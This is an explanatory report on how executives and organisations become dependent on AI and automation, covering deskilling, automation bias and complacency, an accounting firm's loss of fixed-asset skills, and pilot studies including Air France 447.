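# Dependence of Senior Leaders and Organisations on AI

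## What it means for leaders to depend on AI

Senior leaders in companies and governments increasingly use AI systems to summarise what is happening in their organisations, analyse their options and draft their decisions. Suppose a chief executive is considering buying a smaller competitor. On Monday she reads a summary of her own company's sales, costs and staffing that an AI system compiled from several hundred internal reports. On Tuesday the same system gives her an analysis of the competitor, with a valuation and a list of risks. On Wednesday it drafts the memorandum recommending the purchase to the board, and she signs it. She is now responsible for the decision, but her ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one depends on what she knows about the two businesses from other sources.

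A leader's signature is *nominal oversight* if she is formally responsible for a decision but in practice cannot or does not change it. For *meaningful oversight*, she must have the knowledge, time, authority and incentive to detect and correct wrong decisions, and must do so at a measurable rate. The two look identical in the records. The worry about dependence is that leaders and their organisations will lose the ability to do the work, or to check it, while leaders keep signing as before.

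The phrase "AI oversight" can be confusing because it has two meanings. One is AI supervising an organisation for its leaders by reading reports, tracking performance and bringing problems to their attention. The other is people supervising AI, which is what policymakers want when they ask for a "human in the loop". When leaders depend on AI to supervise the organisation, supervising the AI becomes harder. Suppose the system reports that customer complaints are steady and then recommends cutting the support team. To check that advice, the chief executive needs to know what customers are experiencing. If the system's report is her only source, any error in it will also affect her check. A few years earlier, an analyst would have read the complaints, and she might have read some herself.

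*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because good supervision takes vigilance, knowledge of the field and a grasp of the current situation, and people lose all three when they only approve work that a machine has done. It is a position paper, and the overseers it describes are mostly software developers, so applying its argument to executives is an inference.

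### Forms of dependence

*Skill dependence* means that people can no longer do or judge a task without AI. A finance director who has let AI build every valuation for three years may be unable to see that the latest one assumes an absurd growth rate. Skill dependence results from *deskilling*, or skill erosion, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the task. The finance director has lost an ability, while a junior analyst who has never built a valuation by hand is failing to acquire it and may be finance director in fifteen years.

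*Cognitive offloading* is using a tool to reduce the mental effort a task requires. People have done this since they first kept written accounts, and most of it is harmless. It causes deskilling when the effort it removes was also the practice that maintained a skill the person still needs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes overreliance, a single misjudgement about when to trust AI, from overdependence, a habit of substituting its output for one's own judgement.

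*Information dependence* means that people see the organisation only through what AI selects and summarises for them. A leader can have it even if her skills are intact. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director at Serviceplan, gives an example that she calls "choosing from a predefined menu". A firm wants to enter a new market, and its strategy team has AI analyse competitors, demand and the firm's own capabilities. Within minutes, the system offers a handful of directions. The leadership team examines them, perhaps rigorously, but nobody asks whether they were the right ones to examine.

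Executives had an incomplete view of their organisations long before AI. Charter, a workplace research and media company, reported on work by the consultancy BCG and Columbia Business School in which 80% of executives thought employees were well informed about their company's AI strategy, compared with 29% of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody). An AI system that reads everything might correct that view, since it has no career reason to hide bad news from the boss. The danger is that it becomes executives' only source of information, leaving nothing to contradict it.

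*Supplier dependence* is a different problem, which even organisations with skilled staff can have. It means the organisation cannot quickly replace a particular AI system. For example, a bank might run its board papers, credit reviews and contract checks on one company's model. If that company withdraws the model, the bank has to reconnect its data, rewrite its instructions and test everything again, even if an equally good rival is available the same day. Until that work is done, the bank has to rely on its *fallback capability*, which is what it can still do, and how well, when the AI system is unavailable.

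Leaders can also miss errors that they are able to catch. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. For example, a chief operating officer compares the first twenty AI reports on suppliers with the underlying contracts, finds nothing wrong and stops checking, although one report in thirty contains a serious mistake. Checking less is not always complacent, since a very reliable system needs less checking. But research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* links complacency to highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

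*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The chief executive makes the first error if she accepts the AI's valuation even though her head of sales has told her that the competitor's largest customer is leaving. She makes the second if she misses a lawsuit mentioned in the competitor's accounts because it was not on the AI's list of risks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both errors in an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings cut participants' errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without software.

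Experience is a weak defence against complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A board of twelve may therefore make the same error as a director working alone. The difference between complacency and deskilling still matters in practice, because a complacent director who starts checking will find the mistakes, while a deskilled one may miss them even after a week of checking.

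### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the standard account of how automation weakens people's ability to supervise it. The paper dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate every task they know how to automate. Operators are left with the remaining tasks, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

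Operators need more skill to take over from an automated system than they needed to run the plant normally, because by then something has usually gone wrong. Yet skills fade without use, and an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost them. Knowledge also fades, since people recall what they use often. The understanding needed to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", not through classroom teaching. An operator who must step in suddenly also lacks a sense of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop it.

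Operators also struggle to monitor the machine. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers can add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought it a more serious difficulty that the operator has to judge whether the machine is deciding well, when the owners installed it because it decides better than the operator does. She called this an "impossible task" and thought the operator could at most judge, at some general level, whether the decisions looked acceptable.

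The loss of skill may not show at first, because the first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators, who bring their old skills with them. Their successors will not have those skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else giving them simulators, though nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on human training.

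*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models a version of that last point mathematically. An organization checks its work with both an automated checker and people, and decides how much to spend on keeping the people in practice. The better the checker, the fewer errors extra human skill prevents while the checker is working, so the organization has less reason to spend on practice. In a numerical illustration, people and the weakest checker together catch 86.8% of errors. With the strongest checker they catch 99.3%, and the organization stops routine practice altogether. If the checker then fails, people on their own catch 75.0% of errors in the first case and 21.5% in the second.

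The second organization can recover some of this by being more suspicious. If it lets its *false alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn, rise from 5% to 20%, its detection rate at the moment of failure rises to 50.6%. These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements of any real firm. But the model does show that the skill can be lost without anyone being careless. Its managers foresee the loss and accept it because the better checker lowers their expected costs overall.

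Most of this also applies to chief executives. AI takes over routine budgets and ordinary acquisitions, leaving them to handle unprecedented deals with less recent practice. Bainbridge also cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have worked on its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they did not have to think about it. An executive who reads a one-page AI summary instead of twelve untidy reports may also learn less.

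### Why executive work may be a bad case

Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which favours executives. A chief executive usually has weeks to consider an acquisition, whereas a pilot may have seconds to act. The chief executive can also ask for a second opinion or postpone the decision.

In other respects the chief executive's position looks worse than the plant operator's. According to the consultancy BCG, people develop judgement by tackling a problem with incomplete information, making a decision, seeing what happens and then revising their picture of how things work. The operator sees what happens within minutes, but the chief executive may wait five years to learn whether an acquisition was wise. By then interest rates may have moved, two rivals may have merged and half of the team that did the deal may have left.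 If the acquisition went badly, she can blame the price, the integration or the economy, and often nobody can show that she is wrong. If she lost a little judgement each year, it would be hard for her or anyone else to notice.

AI can also supply the feedback that teams rely on. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes product teams that use AI to generate ideas, screen them and test them on simulated customers. Such a team can iterate very fast while drifting away from what real customers want, and nobody notices the gap in human judgement until a novel problem arises.

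The other difficulty is keeping in practice. Research reviewed by Gan and Gan suggests that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and executive work is nearly all cognitive. Some professions guard against this loss by requiring a minimum amount of practice. A licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, must pass an operating test every year, and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. No comparable rule makes a chief executive value a company unaided once a quarter, and no simulator reproduces a merger and its consequences. Her errors may also go uncorrected. A co-pilot has a duty to speak up, but a chief executive's subordinates depend on her for promotion, and her board works largely from papers that her office prepares.

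All of this is inferred from the nature of the job. It gives reason to expect that executives would lose skills without it being obvious, but it is not evidence that they have.

### What leaders say about themselves

In August 2026 Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026) reported in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of the 1,547 managers and 16.3% of the 2,952 individual contributors. If the executives were a random sample, their figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The gap between executives and individual contributors is far larger than that, but the gap between executives and managers is too small to be meaningful. The difference is therefore between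 people who manage others and people who do not, and executives do not stand out from other managers. Charter also counted vice presidents, owners and founders as executives, so the group is much broader than chief executives.

Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, offers several explanations. Leaders mostly want the broad picture, which AI supplies well, while other staff work on specifics, where its gaps show. Leaders are also under pressure to have answers quickly. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that executives in the survey were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. More executives than workers said they always or usually check AI output before using it (81% against 71%), but executives were also 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Elliott thinks this is because they are less afraid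 of losing their jobs over a mistake. He describes a chief financial officer who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on it, although she knows the context and has spent weeks on the work. If this is common, AI is weakening one of the few checks senior leaders have, the judgement of better-informed colleagues.

The survey report interprets the trust figures as a sign of cognitive offloading, which is more than the survey question can support. Peck points out that the survey recorded stated trust, not whether executives follow AI advice when the decision matters. The survey also can't distinguish misplaced trust from sound trust. On many questions, current models are better informed than the executive asking, and an executive who says so may be judging correctly.

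It is also unclear how much leaders use AI. Charter surveyed only people who already do. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and Charter reported that 69% of them used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28% not at all. But Futurism reported on a survey by the market research agency 3Gem in which 62% of 200 British business leaders said they used AI to make "most decisions". These results are hard to reconcile. Bloom's figures deserve more weight, at least for the period when he asked, because his sample is about thirty times larger and a question about hours leaves less room for boasting.

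BCG's 2026 study dealt more directly with lost skills. Of 70 top executives and other senior leaders in several industries, half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Almost 90% cited people relying on AI output without challenging it, and 53% cited slower development of junior staff. They rated judgement and decision-making as the skill most at risk. One leader described an "autopilot trap", in which experienced people let AI judge for them out of habit and under time pressure. BCG adds that such people can still appear to be high performers while their own judgement weakens. A third of the companies had not explicitly discussed the problem, and only one in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives.

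Half of the 70 leaders is only 35 people, and even if BCG had drawn its sample at random, the true share could lie anywhere from about 38% to 62%. BCG also sells advice on the problem it was asking about. The leaders described what they saw in their organisations, and nobody tested them or their staff. A manager who sees a team approve AI-written analysis without checking it cannot tell from this alone whether the team has forgotten how to do the analysis or has stopped bothering. Finding out requires testing the team without the software.

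## An accounting firm that switched off its software

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm carried out such a test by accident. It replaced a program that had handled one specialised task for seven years, and its accountants could not do the task themselves. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. They use pseudonyms for the people they quote and for the firm, which they call AccComp. AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees and revenue of about €130 million a year. One of its units did the accounts of other companies, including large energy companies.

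The researchers discovered the loss of skill while studying automation in general. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 of the firm's accountants and managers, and three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work the old program used to do. Companies seldom let outsiders study a failure of this kind, so the researchers kept going back. By September 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at the company that sold the program and one at the national association of accounting firms. Only four of the 16 had experienced the loss of skill themselves. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), drew on the first 18 interviews and differs on some details. For example, it reports that the firm used the program for over a decade.

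### The task and the program

The task was fixed-asset accounting, which means tracking the value of things a company owns and uses for years, such as vehicles, machines and buildings. A company spreads the price of a machine over several years instead of counting it all as a cost in the year it buys it, and accountants call each year's share depreciation. This is hard in Finland because the accounts and the tax return can follow different schedules.

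Suppose a power company buys a pump for €100,000. In its accounts it writes off €20,000 a year for five years, but the tax rules let it deduct only €10,000 a year for ten years. After the first year, €10,000 of depreciation is in the accounts but not yet in the tax return. Finnish accountants call this "shelf depreciation", because the amount sits on the shelf until the company can use it. After five years the accounts value the pump at zero, but the company still has €50,000 left to deduct, which it does at €10,000 a year over the next five years.

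An accountant has to record these differences every year and allocate them to the right assets. This is easy for one pump but harder for an energy company, which may own thousands of assets bought in different years, and the rules change often. If the accountant skips this, the accounts and the tax figures diverge, and after a few years it is hard to find where the mismatch began. The law and the tax office offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work. They are also legally responsible for it. Misreporting can lead to extra tax for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

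Until 2008 AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. Then the firm bought a program the researchers call FAMSyst. An accountant typed in what an asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the program did the calculations, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. If the tax office queried an unusual item, the report often contained an answer that the accountant could paste into the reply. The program was updated by its vendor whenever the law changed and made almost no mistakes. The tax office, which used to query AccComp's reports regularly, now seldom had reason to.

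### What happened after the firm removed it

In 2015 senior managers decided to move all accounting onto one central system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The managers did not realise how much the old program had been doing, and the accountants could not tell them because they did not fully know either. One of them, Amy, said "we kind of didn't even know" that the program allocated the depreciation differences, or that anybody had to. Another recalled that the people planning the new system had left out the allocation function, which they called a "luxury feature".

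AccComp had an in-house expert, a "key user" whose job was to keep up with the rules and teach the others. The key user was unhappy about the decision and left soon afterwards.

For two years nobody allocated the differences. The sources differ on who found the errors. According to the 2018 paper, the accountants noticed after about a year that the balance sheets did not match. According to the 2023 article, the tax agency and clients started asking about mismatches some months after the change. Rinta-Kahila (2024) writes in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI* that a client found the errors. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. AccComp had to call in consultants from the company whose program it had dropped. They used a spreadsheet model to trace the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said this saved the firm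 from sanctions. Neither paper gives the size of the errors or the cost of fixing them.

The accountants pleaded with their managers to build the missing functions into the new system. The managers refused at first, because they thought the knowledge should be in the accountants' heads, not in a computer system. Rinta-Kahila told Digital Nation, in *AI and skillsets*, that the managers' attitude was "you are a fixed asset accountant and you should be able to do this".

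So the accountants relearned the task. They read the tax rules and the old program's manual. They used the old client records still in the program to work backwards from its reports and see how it had reached its figures. They also worked through example cases together and wrote manuals for their successors. The firm sent them on chamber of commerce courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant, who had done a little fixed-asset work on the side, now spent most of her time on it and disliked the change. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but asked each team to keep the know-how among its members.

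### The loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show how each factor raises or lowers the others. They adapted a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". Senge's example is a tired person who drinks coffee. Coffee works faster than exercise or better sleep, so the person neglects both and comes to need more coffee.

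Fixed-asset accounting at AccComp was difficult and tedious. The accountants could make it easier by doing it attentively until they became fast, or they could get immediate relief by handing it to the program. Handing it over was reasonable and freed time for other work. But the program worked so well that the accountants became complacent, and three habits weakened.

One was *activity awareness*, which means following the steps of the work even when a machine carries them out. The program had a help function that explained what it was doing, but the accountants rarely used it. They also let their *competence maintenance* lapse and stopped keeping up with the tax rules. Amy often tuned out during internal training because the vendor would build any change in the law into the program. Finally, they neglected *output assessment*, or checking the results. They sent reports to the tax agency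 without examining them, although they were legally responsible for their contents.

As these habits weakened, so did the accountants' skills, which made them more reliant on the program. They could not feel this happening because they were no longer doing the work themselves, even though doing it by hand again would have taken more and more effort.

A second loop involved the managers. The program saved time and caused no visible problems, so they had no obvious business reason to insist on training. They required only the key user to attend the vendor's courses, though they encouraged everyone else to go, and they never assessed the other accountants' fixed-asset skills. John, the team leader, said that nobody had recognised the risk at the time. The managers relied on a single expert, whose resignation would leave the firm with none, and they then made a decision that the expert disliked.

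The evidence for these loops is weaker than the evidence for the events. It is hard to dispute that AccComp produced wrong balance sheets and needed outsiders to correct them. The loops are an interpretation, based largely on what people remembered about earlier years. Nobody measured the accountants' skills before, during or after their time with the program. The researchers showed the diagram to four practitioners at two other accounting firms, who found it clear and relevant. But the four had read a summary of it beforehand, and their approval did not test whether the loops had actually occurred.

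The case also involves two kinds of deskilling. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm, had done the work before the firm adopted the program and had since lost some of her ability. Amy had never done it by hand, so she had little ability to lose. In 2015 the firm needed both of them to do the work by hand, but only Sue could be said to be relearning it.

### Why nobody noticed

Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, says in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025) that the system was in a way "too perfect". AccComp's main evidence of its accountants' skill was the reports they sent out, but the program was producing those reports. Anyone judging the accountants by their output would have concluded that they had improved after 2008. The tax office and the auditors had no complaints. The help function may also have contributed, because the accountants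 knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

But the problem was not hard to find once somebody looked. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. A manager could have asked the same question years earlier, while the program was still running, but nobody at AccComp had checked for skill erosion, so it stayed hidden until the program was gone.

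In 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggested that hidden erosion of skills might explain why some studies of workplace software had found deskilling while others, including one by Sayed on enterprise resource planning systems, had not. If skills erode unnoticed while a system is working, a study of people using it could miss the loss. This explanation is plausible, but it could also be used to dismiss any reassuring result, and only a test without the software would settle the matter.

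### How far the case carries

AccComp is one firm, and the researchers studied it because something had gone wrong. Other firms may have dropped similar programs without trouble, and those cases would have gone unstudied. FAMSyst followed fixed rules, so it was not AI in the current sense. It was also nearly always right, which made the accountants' trust in it close to justified. Their task was complicated but routine, and it had correct answers.

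The last of these differences suggests that executives could be worse off. AccComp found its errors because two sets of figures did not match and outsiders were asking why. It recovered because there were rules to read, old reports to copy and consultants who knew the answers. A leadership team that had lost its judgement about acquisitions would have no tax office to point out the mistake and no manual to relearn from. However, an executive who argues with an AI system's analysis and rewrites its drafts is still practising her judgement, which the accountants had largely stopped doing, so her skills will not necessarily fade as theirs did.

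The effect of the difference in technology is less clear. If an AI system makes occasional obvious mistakes, its users may stay alert. But Joona Ruissalo, another of the researchers, told Athow that its answers can look convincing even when they are partly made up. He added that the supplier can change the model behind a prompt that has worked for a long time, whereas AccComp knew when it lost its program. The team now uses the case in teaching. In *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues raise the same questions about machine learning and large language models.

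Some parts of the mechanism do not depend on fixed rules or routine work. When a system's output is good, people have less reason to check it or to practise without it. An organisation that measures only what people and machines produce together cannot tell what the people could do alone. And if nobody knows everything a system does, nobody can say what its replacement must do. The same failure as the missing allocations could therefore occur in work much closer to a chief executive's. Suppose a company uses AI to prepare its board papers, and the system corrects for two divisions both counting sales to the same customer, although nobody asked it to and nobody knows it does. The company then changes to a system that adds the two figures together, and the board approves a budget based on sales that do not exist.

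A firm in AccComp's position today could ask another AI system to explain the old reports or take over the work, and would probably recover faster. The firm would still need someone who could tell whether the new system had left out a step.

### After the system is gone

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the expertise missing after an organisation withdraws an AI system. Frimpong argues that organisations often expect the old ability to come back by itself, but cites the 2018 AccComp paper as evidence for the difficulties that follow, so this is not independent support. Frimpong also describes a tool that Amazon developed to score job applicants and then dropped, but found no verified account of how it had affected recruiters' judgement. Researchers know very little about what happens to people's skills after an organisation removes a system, which is partly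 why a single accounting firm gets so much attention.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers either use their own skill or use AI, and tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. Their skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, then in the simplest version of the model a group of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone has lost their skill, the group returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below a much lower threshold, 0.32 with Lambiotte's default settings. If the value falls to 0.6, for example, everyone would be better off as the experts they used to be, but they all stay with AI. The first person to give it up would be a beginner again and do worse than the others,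 so the others would have no reason to follow.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forget. Lambiotte describes lost skill as a switching cost that people face when they stop using AI, and that grows the longer they have used it. In a fuller version of the model, a temporary period of low prices can leave a population relying on AI even after prices rise again. The model is theoretical, and its workers are very simple. They cannot plan ahead and have no managers. At AccComp, managers ordered everyone to stop using the program at once. Left to themselves, the accountants would have kept it, as the model would predict.

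Relearning also takes time, and Gan and Gan point out that retraining begun after a system fails cannot protect the decisions made before the training takes effect. In one of their examples, new training takes four periods to work and people lose a tenth of their skill each period. To stay above the minimum throughout, the organisation must start with about 37% more skill than it needs. AccComp started with less than it needed, and its clients received wrong balance sheets while it caught up.

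Buying the program may have been the right decision. Rinta-Kahila reports that the accounting manager still considers it highly beneficial, and it produced almost faultless reports for seven years. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) also notes that involving a worker who performs worse than the AI builds the worker's skill but lowers output now. To maintain skills, Penttinen and Ruissalo recommend workshops on unusual cases, practice without automation and regular audits in which employees justify an output. The 2023 article left the question of which measures work to future research. AccComp could have learned most of what it needed to know by preparing one client's accounts by hand in 2015, while FAMSyst was still running, and comparing the results.

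## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Pilots whose autopilot disconnects may have less than a minute to respond correctly, whereas AccComp's accountants had about two years to relearn their task. The evidence about pilots is also much better, because flight recorders preserve what they did, simulators let researchers test them without the automation, and psychologists have run decades of experiments on tasks modelled on the cockpit.

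### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later it was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours; the other was 37 and had 6,547. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority BEA, gives a second-by-second account of what followed. It draws on the flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed after 23 months.

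An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. At 2:10 a.m. ice crystals probably blocked them, and the computers began receiving speeds that disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls engine thrust. As the pilots took over the flying, the flight controls also switched to a mode without stall protection. Normally the computers prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Several computers had detected the problem with the speeds, but no message on the pilots' display identified it.

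BEA simulated the first 50 seconds and found that if the pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in its pitch or altitude. Instead he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning came on and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot applied full power and raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither man mentioned the warning.

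When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. By then the stall warning was misleading too, because the computers rejected the readings that triggered it whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. It went silent while the aircraft was deeply stalled and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling.

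Automation bias may have contributed. The flight director, a pair of green bars that show the pilot where to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. At times the bars indicated a climb while the stall warning was sounding. The BEA thought the pilot might have followed the bars, and that they might have made him doubt the warning, but the flight recorders can't show what he was thinking.

BEA listed "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" among the factors that contributed to the crash. The co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet. They could not have learned on the job, because airline pilots do not normally fly by hand at cruising altitude. Writers on automation often treat the crash as a case of lost skill, but this is closer to failing to acquire one. BEA did mention an internal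 Air France safety review, which had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly, but it had no earlier measurement of these two co-pilots to compare with. The other contributing factors it listed included the confusing displays, the shock of the autopilot disconnecting and the breakdown of teamwork.

BEA also examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and every crew kept the aircraft within its safe limits. BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed. Four crews did not correctly identify the problem, and most of those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. Poor diagnosis was therefore common, and Air France 447 differed in how the pilot handled the aircraft. The other crews mostly held theirs steady, or descended, until the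 speed readings returned.

Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that the probes could ice up. Air France had begun replacing them, and had modified its first aircraft the day before the flight left Rio. In the meantime, they all considered the risk under control, partly because a procedure existed. Nobody had noticed that crews were not using it. Like AccComp's managers, they were relying on a human ability they had not checked.

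### Testing pilots without the automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which navigates a route the pilots enter in advance. They flew into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used, with different parts of the automation switched off. The researchers supplied a co-pilot who carried out tasks on request but never pointed out a mistake.

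The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. With both off, they strayed more than 300 feet from five of 48 assigned altitudes on arrival, compared with one of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when the researchers took away the flight management computer and had them navigate with radio beacons and charts. All 16 had learned this in training, and none still practised it. Nearly all could still work the equipment well enough to tune a beacon and fly to it. The serious errors came when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after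 breaking off the landing. Only one of the 16 finished without an error. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight was "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers had secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures. They then made instruments fail. The table shows the percentage of the 16 pilots who did each thing.

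| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed from altitude or heading, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Wrong heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| False airspeed on all displays | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but about a third did not check the second altimeter or heading indicator, which were working. The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

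Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so their results are consistent with skills fading but do not prove it. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did test the same people before and after a break. They trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills lasted well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

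Watching the automation closely may help pilots keep those skills. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots in Casner's study whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers suspect that pilots who let their minds wander while the computer navigates get less practice at following a flight. Some pilots may also simply be less attentive, and therefore worse at navigating, whether or not they have used automation.

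The difference between hand-flying and navigation is worrying for people whose work is judgement. A chief executive's work has no equivalent of the hand-eye skills that pilots kept. It is closer to the navigation they had trouble with, because she has to know where the company stands against its plan, decide what should happen next and work out why two figures disagree. The pilots' most common mistake with the altimeter would also be easy to make in a boardroom. A director might remark that a sales figure looks odd, but nobody compares it with another source and the board goes on using it.

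The comparison between pilots and executives has limits. Navigating by beacon is a fixed procedure that these pilots never used at work, while an executive who hands her valuations to AI still makes many other judgements every week. Tests in a flight simulator cannot show how much practice in one kind of judgement preserves skill in another.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Pilots can also miss a fault that they have the skill to recognise. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that automation makes people complacent. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The share of faults the system caught stayed constant for one group and switched between about 88% and 56% every ten minutes for the other.

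People whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about 82%. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. But when the volunteers only had to watch the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore appeared when people had other work to do and the automation gave them no reason to keep looking at it, as is the case for most executives who use a good AI system.

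To study automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulation with gauges that were always right (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Some students also had a computer aid, usually right, that told them when something needed attention and what to do. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time. They could have caught the error by checking the gauges, and would have been more likely to do so without the aid.

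The same three researchers then tested whether accountability would help, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Making students accountable for something else, such as how fast they responded, did not have the same benefit. A bank that judges its credit officers on how many AI recommendations they process in a day is therefore unlikely to get this benefit, even if each officer has to sign every decision.

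The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In an earlier simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But they may have been more careful people to begin with, so an airline might not get the same result by making other pilots feel accountable.

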